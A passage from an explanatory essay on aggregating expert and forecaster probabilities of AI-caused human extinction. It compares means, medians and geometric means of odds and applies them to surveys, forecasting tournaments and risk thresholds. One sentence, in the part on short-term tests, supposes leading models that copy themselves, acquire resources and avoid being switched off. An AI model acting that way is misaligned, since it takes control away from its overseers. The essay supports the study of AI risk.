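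High answers still account for most of the survey's mean. The shares above don't determine the average answer within each group, but suppose respondents who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%. The remaining 26% of respondents would then have to average about 52% to produce the overall mean, and their answers would account for about three quarters of it.

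The form of the question may affect how low a probability people are willing to give. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) that gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format.

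AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant numbers as tiny as 0.0001%. Someone who believed that number but felt obliged to type a whole percentage would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also answered 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded versions of one in a million. AI Impacts accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean.

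The tournament's forecasters gave much smaller numbers. Leaving out seven who answered exactly zero, the 5th and 95th percentiles of their forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were about one in a million and 37%. This range spans more than five orders of magnitude, as wide as the widest examples in the earlier tables. But the answers were not spread evenly across it. The median superforecaster gave more than six times the range's logarithmic midpoint of 0.06%.

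The mean can be many times the median for shorter periods, because the median is so low. The 88 superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. If one of them had answered 1%, that answer alone would have raised the mean to more than 100 times the median.

In Kauk's main experiment, by contrast, 241 large language models answered AI Impacts' general question. Their median was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with between 0% and 70% for the middle 90% of researchers in 2023. The models' answers varied so little that the choice between mean and median hardly matters.

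### Five forecasters and three rules

The three common rules for combining a group's answers into a single probability are the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds.

Suppose five people estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. The odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1, and their product is $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of that product, 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%.

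The table shows what happens if only the most sceptical person's answer changes.

| Most sceptical answer | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |
| 0%, left out of the pool | 16.5% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

As with one person's hypotheses, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If a group contains both, the geometric mean is undefined because calculating it requires multiplying zero by infinity. Kauk reports that the researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%, so the geometric mean of odds for that survey is undefined unless an analyst first alters the data.

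There are two obvious ways to handle the zeros. One is to leave them out, but that removes the most reassuring answers and raises the result, in the example from 3.5% to 8.1%. The other is to replace each zero with a small number, but the analyst has to choose that number, and someone who types 0% might mean 0.4%, one in a billion, or that the question is silly.

The choice of replacement value matters more when a larger share of people answered zero. The 5th percentile of the 2023 answers was 0%, so at least 5% of respondents answered 0% or something that rounds to it. If 5% of a group's answers are zeros, replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% divides the pooled odds by $1000^{0.05}$, or about 1.4. In the group of five, where the one zero makes up 20% of the answers, the same choice divides them by about 4.

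The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high estimates. If the most worried of the five had said 90% instead of 50%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 13.2% to 21.2%, while the median would not change. The median is therefore hard for one person to manipulate, which is useful if some respondents exaggerate to make a point. One person also has less effect on the mean in a larger survey. If one of the 59 summit attendees had changed their answer from 25% to 95%, the mean would have risen by only about 1.2 percentage points.

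### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Many forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling, for both theoretical and empirical reasons. The theoretical argument is that a good pooling rule should give the same answer whether forecasters pool before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a probability of 2% and another thinks 50%. Both then see evidence that they consider four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by 4. Under this argument, pooling their original odds and multiplying the result by 4 should give the same answer as pooling their updated odds.

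| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 26%, then 58% | 8% and 80%, then 44% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5%, then 36% | 8% and 80%, then 36% |

The geometric mean of odds passes the test because multiplying every person's odds by 4 also multiplies their geometric mean by 4. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian. The median of an odd number of answers also passes, because the evidence doesn't change the order of the forecasters.

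Supporters of the arithmetic mean rightly reply that it fails the test only if the forecasters' weights stay fixed. They treat the two forecasters as rival hypotheses, so the evidence should also change how much weight each gets. The forecaster who said 50% had considered the evidence more likely than the one who said 2% had, in a ratio of 2.5 to 1.06. Adjusting the weights from 50:50 to about 70:30 in the first forecaster's favour gives a pooled estimate of 58%, the same as pooling before the update.

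The empirical argument for the geometric mean of odds comes from forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known. In two large comparisons, one using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this method scored better than both the arithmetic mean and the median. In experiments from 1978, the geometric mean of odds performed about as well as the arithmetic mean, though the pooled forecasts may have fallen in a range where the two methods give similar results.

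This evidence is a weak guide to pooling estimates of AI catastrophe. On an ordinary question, forecasters might say 1% and 3%. The arithmetic mean is then 2% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, so it takes a great many resolved questions to show which is better. When the answers are 0.1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is about eight times the geometric mean of odds, but few questions with such wide disagreement have been resolved. Some participants in the debate have proposed repeating the comparison on questions where forecasters disagree widely. They mostly expect the geometric mean or the median to do well there, because the arithmetic mean barely depends on how low the lowest answers are.

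### Pushing the pooled estimate further out

Some forecasters "extremise" the pooled estimate by multiplying the average log odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. They do this because each person may know something the others don't, so the group has more evidence than any one member. A theoretical result from 2021 supports extremising, but in at least one comparison the extremised pool did slightly worse than the plain geometric mean of odds.

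For rare events, the direction of the push depends on the starting point. Suppose three people all begin with a base rate of 1% for some disaster. Each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence that raises their own estimate to 5%. Every average of their answers is 5%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence should be far more worried. If $o_0$ is the odds for the base rate and $o_i$ the odds for each person, the combined odds are

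$$o = o_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 5.2, and three such multiplications raise the probability from 1% to 59%. Extremising the 5% estimate by a factor of 1.5 would lower it to 1.2% if done away from 50%, but raise it to 10.7% if done away from the base rate of 1%.

Nobody has a base rate for AI causing human extinction, so it is unclear which way to push the pooled estimate. The case for pushing it at all is also weaker if people share most of their evidence, as AI researchers who have read the same arguments do. Language models are an extreme case of shared evidence. In Kauk's experiment, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo what humans have written. Pooling 241 of their answers adds far less information than pooling answers from 241 people who had each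 investigated the question independently.

### Cases where the arithmetic mean is better

The main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that it can lead to absurd decisions when estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. In one counterexample from the debate, two surveyors estimate the chance that a rented holiday house will collapse on any given night. One says 50% and the other says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which makes the house seem safer than the drive there. But anyone who thinks the first surveyor might well be right should sleep elsewhere, as the arithmetic mean of 25% implies.

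In the same example, the average probability of 25% is useful for deciding whether to stay tonight but misleading for estimating how long the house will stand. If the second surveyor is right, the house will stand for ten trillion nights on average, so with equal trust in the two surveyors, the expected number of nights before it collapses is about five trillion. Someone who applied the 25% afresh each night would expect the house to last four nights.

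A defender of the geometric mean can answer that the second surveyor's number is not believable as a considered opinion. A competent surveyor who heard a colleague say 50% would worry about having missed something and give a higher number. If the surveyor had found a plain mistake in the colleague's reasoning and still said one in ten trillion, the low figure would deserve much more weight. So part of the disagreement about the rules is about what the answers represent.

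The geometric mean also depends on how finely forecasters divide the outcomes, which is a problem even when their answers are close. Suppose two people each put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. One splits it into 1% for human extinction and 19% for permanent disempowerment, and the other reverses those numbers. The geometric rule for three or more outcomes multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives a pooled probability of catastrophe of about 9.8%, although both people said 20%.

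| Outcome | First person | Second person | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 19% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 19% | 1% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90.2% |

The geometric pool gives a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe, although both people put it at 20%. It would have been 20% if they had answered only the question "catastrophe or not?" The arithmetic mean is 20% in both cases. The researchers' survey combines extinction and disempowerment in one question, so a geometric pool of its answers could change if AI Impacts split the question in two, even if no respondent changed their mind.

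### Choosing a rule for the disagreement about AI

Some people who recommend the geometric mean of odds accept these objections. They would use it for forecasters who have each weighed everything they know, including the fact that others disagree, and use the arithmetic mean for models or hypotheses with mutually exclusive assumptions, exactly one of which is correct. In that case the arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability, as it does for one person's own hypotheses.

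*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who answered 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is right and we can't tell which, 5.5% is the better figure. If each expert has noticed some of the relevant considerations and missed others, the truth may lie between their answers, and 3.2% is a reasonable estimate.

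For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to work through their disagreement about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, predicted a 20% chance. The sceptical ones, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. If the two groups get equal weight, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

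If we treat the two groups as rival accounts of the world, a weighted arithmetic mean gives the lower figure, 1.7%, when the concerned group has a weight of 8% and the sceptical group 92%. For these two numbers, using the geometric mean of odds is therefore equivalent to thinking that the sceptics are more than eleven times as likely to be right. That might be a fair judgement, given that superforecasters have a better record on short-term questions, but it should be made deliberately. If we have no view about who is right, the total-probability argument again gives 10%.

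The right way to pool answers also depends on how people produced them. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey answer alone and spend about a quarter of an hour on the questionnaire, so few of them can take account of everyone else's reasons. The tournament's forecasters debated in teams and wrote down their arguments, and its organisers rewarded them partly for predicting the forecasts of others. The geometric mean of odds is meant for considered opinions, and the tournament's answers are closer to this kind of opinion, though its two groups still differed by a factor of eight on extinction.

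The rules can also be combined. Suppose that, of the five forecasters who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the first three think it is easy to make advanced AI pursue its designers' aims and the other two think it is hard. People within each camp share a view of the world and differ in how they weigh the details, so the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool their answers. It gives 0.8% for the first camp and 25% for the second. Only one camp can be right about the difficulty, so the arithmetic mean is the natural way to combine these two figures. The pooled estimate is 12.9% if the camps get equal weight and 10.5% if they are weighted by size. Both are much closer to the arithmetic mean of all five answers, 13.2%, than to their geometric mean of odds, 3.5%, because most of the disagreement in this group is between the camps.

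## How far the highest estimates can be trusted

When a belief spans a wide range of probabilities, its mean depends mostly on the upper end. Relying on the 0.87% mean of the log-uniform range from one in a million to 10% therefore requires a reason for stopping the range at 10%, and not at 1% or 50%. For AI, there is little evidence about where the range should stop.

### The case against using the estimates

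In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the academics Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that no forecaster can justify a particular number to a sceptic. They think a government owes people such a justification before it restricts what they can do.

Forecasters often justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, called a reference class. A car insurer, for example, uses the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. For human extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

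A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance, for which no comparable model exists, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

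The head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) then repeated the criticism in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling such a number "a hunch with a percent sign".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and that the two forecast different sets of events. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule. If $\epsilon$ is the 1% floor, their average scores differ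 by only about $\epsilon^2$ under the logarithmic rule and $\epsilon^3$ under the Brier rule. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ under the first rule and $1/\epsilon^6$ under the second.

These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck would mostly cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, the forecasts look too high, because correct 1% forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time. Researchers can therefore detect when someone overestimates ordinary rare events, but they can't show that someone who is accurate about deaths from lightning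 is also accurate about extinction from AI.

### Reasons to suspect inflation

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on extinction risks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

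Critics of the AI Impacts surveys raise similar worries. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, says he declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. He also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who did not respond to the survey either, suspects that people who want to be heard are more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, says it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that her team contacted more people to make the sample more representative.

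Non-response could greatly bias the mean. If the roughly 90% of researchers who didn't reply in December 2024 had given an average estimate of 5%, the mean for everyone would be 6.3% instead of 18.3%. Nobody knows what estimates they would have given, so this shows only how large the bias could be.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range. But they say in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, and that the median might be closer to what we intuitively call a person's true belief. The mean is also the answer to "how likely is it?", so the incentive to report it isn't a bias.

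### Unreliability in both directions

If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to support one of 0.01%. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, given that nobody can forecast that risk. The commenter agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it is high.

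Narayanan and Kapoor reply in advance, in another footnote, that people who cite high estimates to justify restrictions bear the burden of proof. The same would be true of someone who used a low estimate to justify restrictions. One can accept this view about who must justify a policy without believing that the risk is low.

A low mean requires confidence that the high values are wrong. Suppose the criticisms persuade the log-uniform assessor to halve the weight on values above 1%, from 20% to 10%, and spread the removed weight evenly over the lower values. The mean falls from 0.87% to 0.49%. Ruling out everything above 1% would still leave a mean of 0.11%, more than three times the original median. The argument about missing reference classes does not justify going that far.

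Doubt tends to lower estimates that start out high. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the philosopher Toby Ord's figures, points out that some estimates are already so high that the real risk can't be 100 times higher, though it could be orders of magnitude lower. Ord's guess for AI was about 10% over a century. If an assessor gives a published estimate a 50% chance of being right and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, an estimate of 10% falls by nearly half to 5.5%, while an estimate of one in a million rises 5,000-fold to 0.5%.

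### How far apart the tournament's answers were

Estimates in the 2022 tournament differed widely even though the participants had debated the question for months. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out answers of exactly zero. The 29 AI experts agreed more closely about 2100. Apart from two outliers, their answers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.1% to near certainty. Their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned a factor of about 10 billion.

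A log-uniform distribution from 0.1% to 100% has a median of 3.2%, close to the AI experts' median of 3%. Its mean is 14%, and 90% of that mean comes from values above 10%. The experts' upper quartile was 12%, compared with 18% for this distribution, so their mean was probably below 14%. It would still have depended mainly on the roughly one in four experts who answered 12% or more.

People within a group differed much more than the groups' medians did. The medians differed by a factor of 8 for 2100, 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Answers about AI varied somewhat more than answers about nuclear war. These differences don't measure how wrong the answers were, since people can agree and be mistaken. Even if humanity survives until 2100, we won't know from that how likely extinction was.

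The disagreement narrowed only a little during debate. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. He was reluctant to attribute the changes to persuasion, because news about AI could also have changed people's minds.

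Short-term accuracy hasn't settled who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall. Among the experts, accuracy on these questions was not meaningfully related to the level of long-term risk they predicted.

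In the institute's later project with 22 concerned and sceptical participants, the groups began about 25 percentage points apart. Karger said the most informative question they found that would resolve by 2030 would close only about one point of that gap on average. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave this only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

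### Percentages, odds and examples of rare events

The answer-format experiment lowered estimates of the probability of extinction by nearly six orders of magnitude. The institute first asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online, to give their estimates as percentages. It then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events and asked for odds.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
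|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The percentage answers were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger said the change should make people hesitate to treat those groups' numbers as correct, though the institute had not yet repeated the test with either group.

The test changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the odds or the examples caused the drop. One commenter on the institute's announcement thought that odds alone would have a large effect, because a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high and a 0.1% chance feels low. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports this intuition, reporting that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" may therefore need a much smaller number when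 answering in odds. Another commenter suspected that the examples mattered more, and Karger's follow-up work suggests that they matter a great deal. When his team removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number.

These people may have meant only that the risk was very small, so their tiny numbers are no more precise than the 2% they gave before. Examples can also push answers up. Karger asked his interviewer to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The actual figure for stings was about 1 in 50,000.

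A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be three or four. A drop of three orders of magnitude would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.003%.

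The institute reported medians for this test, and the test's effect on the mean could have been much smaller. If one person in ten had still answered at least 10%, the mean would have stayed at 1% or more, even if everyone else had answered 1 in 30 million. To judge whether the highest answers can be trusted, researchers would need to know whether the people who gave them also lowered their estimates.

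A single assessor can test their own upper bound by writing it as both "10%" and "1 in 10" next to a few familiar risks. If they are comfortable with only one version, they haven't yet decided what they believe. Care is needed because, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, another post on the tournament, people usually ignore very unlikely events but tend to give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

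### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Very low estimates can also be unreliable, because the argument behind them may contain an error. Physicists and philosophers discussed this problem in connection with particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that a team of physicists calculated under one set of assumptions that the risk was below 1 in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. After a critic named Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, the team revised the limit to 1 in 50,000. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that with a global catastrophe at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of an error in the safety argument is "far from negligible".

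Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe $C$ if the argument $A$ is sound. The probability we want also includes the case in which it is not:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

This applies the law of total probability to two hypotheses, that a report is sound and that it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

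An argument is sound only if its background theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of failing. Ord and colleagues use error rates elsewhere to estimate how likely such failures are. One analysis suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider was in error.

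Now suppose an AI company publishes an argument that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction by 2100. An assessor finds it convincing but gives it a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case they would put the risk at 10%. The mean is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1%. The median is still one in a million, because the assessor is 99% confident in that value. The table shows what happens when the company improves its case.

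| Company's case | Chance the case fails | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument for 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in a million | 0.1001% |
| One argument for 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in a billion | 0.1000% |
| Two independent arguments for 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1 in a million | 0.0011% |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller has almost no effect on the mean, because the 1% chance that the argument fails keeps the mean at 0.1% or above. A second argument lowers the mean by a factor of about 90, but only if the two cannot fail for the same reason. If both rely on an assumption with a 0.5% chance of being false, the mean is at least 0.05%.

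Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. They reply that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any alternative value is higher. But a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the assessor thought the risk in that case was 0.1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall to 0.0011%. With a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, the mean could range from about one in a million to just over 1%, depending on the risk the assessor assigns to that case.

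Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Correcting for flawed arguments therefore relies on the kind of personal judgement they distrust. But leaving out the correction also relies on a judgement, that the argument can't be wrong, which few people would defend.

### What an assessor should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. An assessor who reports a mean over several orders of magnitude can do this by stating the upper bound, the reason for it, and the share of the mean that comes from the top tenth of the distribution. The share varies a lot between beliefs:

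| Belief about the risk | Mean | Share from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 4% and 6% | 5% | 12% |
| Lognormal, median 0.1%, two orders of magnitude between the 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.27% | 55% |
| Log-uniform between one in a million and 10% | 0.87% | 68% |
| 1 in a million, with a 1% chance of 10% | 0.10% | 99.9% |

The upper tail hardly matters if it contributes only about 10% of the mean. But if values between 3.2% and 10% contribute 68% of it, a reader who thinks those values are too high and caps the range at 3.2% gets a mean of 0.31%.

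The upper bound could be based on a specific hypothesis, such as that safe AGI is very hard to build, on a survey answer, or on the chance that a safety argument has a flaw. A reader can check the first by looking for evidence about the hypothesis, the second by asking the respondents to answer again in odds, and the third by hiring someone to look for the flaw. If the assessor chose 10% only because it was a round number, they should say so, since choosing 20% would have nearly doubled the mean.

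## When the choice of statistic decides whether a risk passes a threshold

The choice between two statistics changes a regulator's decision only when the tolerance threshold lies between them. The table applies four thresholds to the belief that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 is log-uniformly distributed between one in a million and 10%.

| Threshold | Median (0.032%) | Mean (0.87%) | 95th percentile (5.6%) | Share of the distribution below the threshold |
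|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | passes | passes | passes | 100% |
| 1% | passes | passes | fails | 80% |
| 0.1% | passes | fails | fails | 60% |
| 0.01% | fails | fails | fails | 40% |

Comparing a percentile with a threshold tests whether the assessor is confident enough that the risk is below the threshold. The median passes if the assessor is at least 50% confident, and the 95th percentile passes if they are at least 95% confident. This assessor is 60% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, so the median passes and the 95th percentile fails.

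The mean does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence. For this belief, the mean is below the threshold if the assessor is at least 79% confident that the risk is below it. For a lognormal belief with four orders of magnitude between its 5th and 95th percentiles, the required confidence is 92%.

An upper percentile is usually stricter than the mean, but not always. In the earlier example, a company's safety argument puts the risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The 95th percentile is one in a million, but the mean is about 0.1%. A regulator with a threshold of 0.01% would approve the system based on the 95th percentile but refuse it based on the mean.

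The mean also keeps harm within the stated limit over many decisions, which the median does not. Suppose a regulator rules on 1,000 unrelated projects, each of which could cause a serious but survivable accident. For each project, the assessor has the same five equally credible values as before, from 0.001% to 10%. A regulator who applies a 0.5% threshold to the median of 0.1% approves all the projects and expects at most five accidents. If the assessor's beliefs are accurate, there will be about 22, of which about 20 will come from the roughly 200 projects with a risk of 10%.

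An assessor can quickly check whether the choice between mean and median could matter. If the median is a tenth of the threshold, the mean exceeds the threshold only if it is more than ten times the median. The table shows how wide the uncertainty has to be for that to happen.

| Threshold ÷ median | Orders of magnitude needed between the 5th and 95th percentiles (lognormal) | Orders of magnitude needed (log-uniform) |
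|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

These figures hold for thresholds of about 0.01% or lower. At higher thresholds the lognormal needs a somewhat wider range, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The Future Fund's prize thresholds

The contest that Bates entered in 2022 is a real example. Nick Beckstead, who announced it for the Future Fund, estimated that if someone develops AGI by 2070, there is a 15% probability that humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential by losing control of AGI. The Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

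Bates's survey can produce a result on either side of the lower thresholds, depending on the summary.

| Summary of the survey | Estimate | Position against the Fund's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, answers mixed between people | about 9.6% | between 7% and 35% |
| Median, answers mixed between people | just under 3% | below 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, answers mixed between people | 1.6% | below 3% |
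| Mean, each person's own answers | about 17.3% | between 7% and 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds, each person's own answers | 2.3% | below 3% |

Adopting either mean would have left the Fund's estimate roughly unchanged. Adopting the median or any of the geometric means of odds would have lowered it enough for the largest prize.

The announcement did specify the kind of number the Fund wanted. Beckstead described the Fund's probabilities as fair betting odds, at which it would be about equally willing to bet for or against. Someone who sets such odds from several hypotheses has to use the mean of the hypotheses' probabilities. A commenter on Bates's essay, who worked at the foundation behind the Fund but had no role in the contest, argued this and concluded that the relevant figure was 9.65%. Bates thought the wording left room for other averages.

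The thresholds were funding criteria that marked how far an estimate had to move before it would change how the Fund gave away hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody was proposing 7% as a tolerable risk of losing the future. Beckstead explained that large changes would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for the Fund's work. The choice of average never affected a payment, because the Fund's team resigned, its backer FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

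The condition attached to an estimate can matter as much as the choice of statistic. Beckstead also gave a 20% chance that someone develops AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If the 15% applies no matter when AGI arrives, his probability of this catastrophe is 3% from an AGI built by 2043 and 9% from one built by 2100. The same beliefs therefore give 15%, 9% or 3%, and only 3% is below 7%.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

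Many industries already have numeric limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to see how AI companies and regulators could set their own.

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public, unacceptable above this level | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
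| UK nuclear power | The same, broadly acceptable below this level | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| Various industries and countries | An accident that kills 1,000 people | from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year |

The limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so which limit a regulator borrows can matter much more than the choice between the mean and the median.

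The UK nuclear limits are the easiest to apply to extinction because they concern one person's chance of dying. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is part of each person's yearly risk of death. Over the 75 years from 2026 to 2100, a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to 0.75%, and 1 in a million per year adds up to 0.0075%.

The log-uniform belief has a mean of 0.87%, which is above the "unacceptable" level of 0.75%. Its median of 0.032% is between the two levels. In many industries, operators whose risk falls there must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". The choice of statistic would therefore decide whether the activity is forbidden or may continue with more precautions.

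The aviation limit is harder to apply to AI because it is set per flight-hour. If a single AI system ran continuously and each hour counted as a flight-hour, the limit would allow a risk of about 0.066% by 2100. The median of the log-uniform belief is half that and the mean is more than ten times it, so the choice of statistic would again decide whether the risk is within the limit. But if 1,000 systems ran continuously, and each could cause extinction independently at the permitted rate, the total risk by 2100 would be 48%. A limit per flight-hour works in aviation because a crash mostly kills the people on board, and each extra flight adds passengers along with risk. Extinction would kill everybody whichever system caused it, so any limit has to cover all the systems together.

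Some regulators also demand much lower probabilities for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people, and it falls with the square of the number of deaths, to 1 in a billion per year for 1,000 deaths. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would be about 1 in $6 \times 10^{22}$ per year. No assessor could show that an AI system met such a limit, whichever statistic they used.

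The next table compares published estimates with the two UK levels and the Future Fund's 7%. The surveys cover different outcomes, and only the summit's estimate and the invented belief have an end date.

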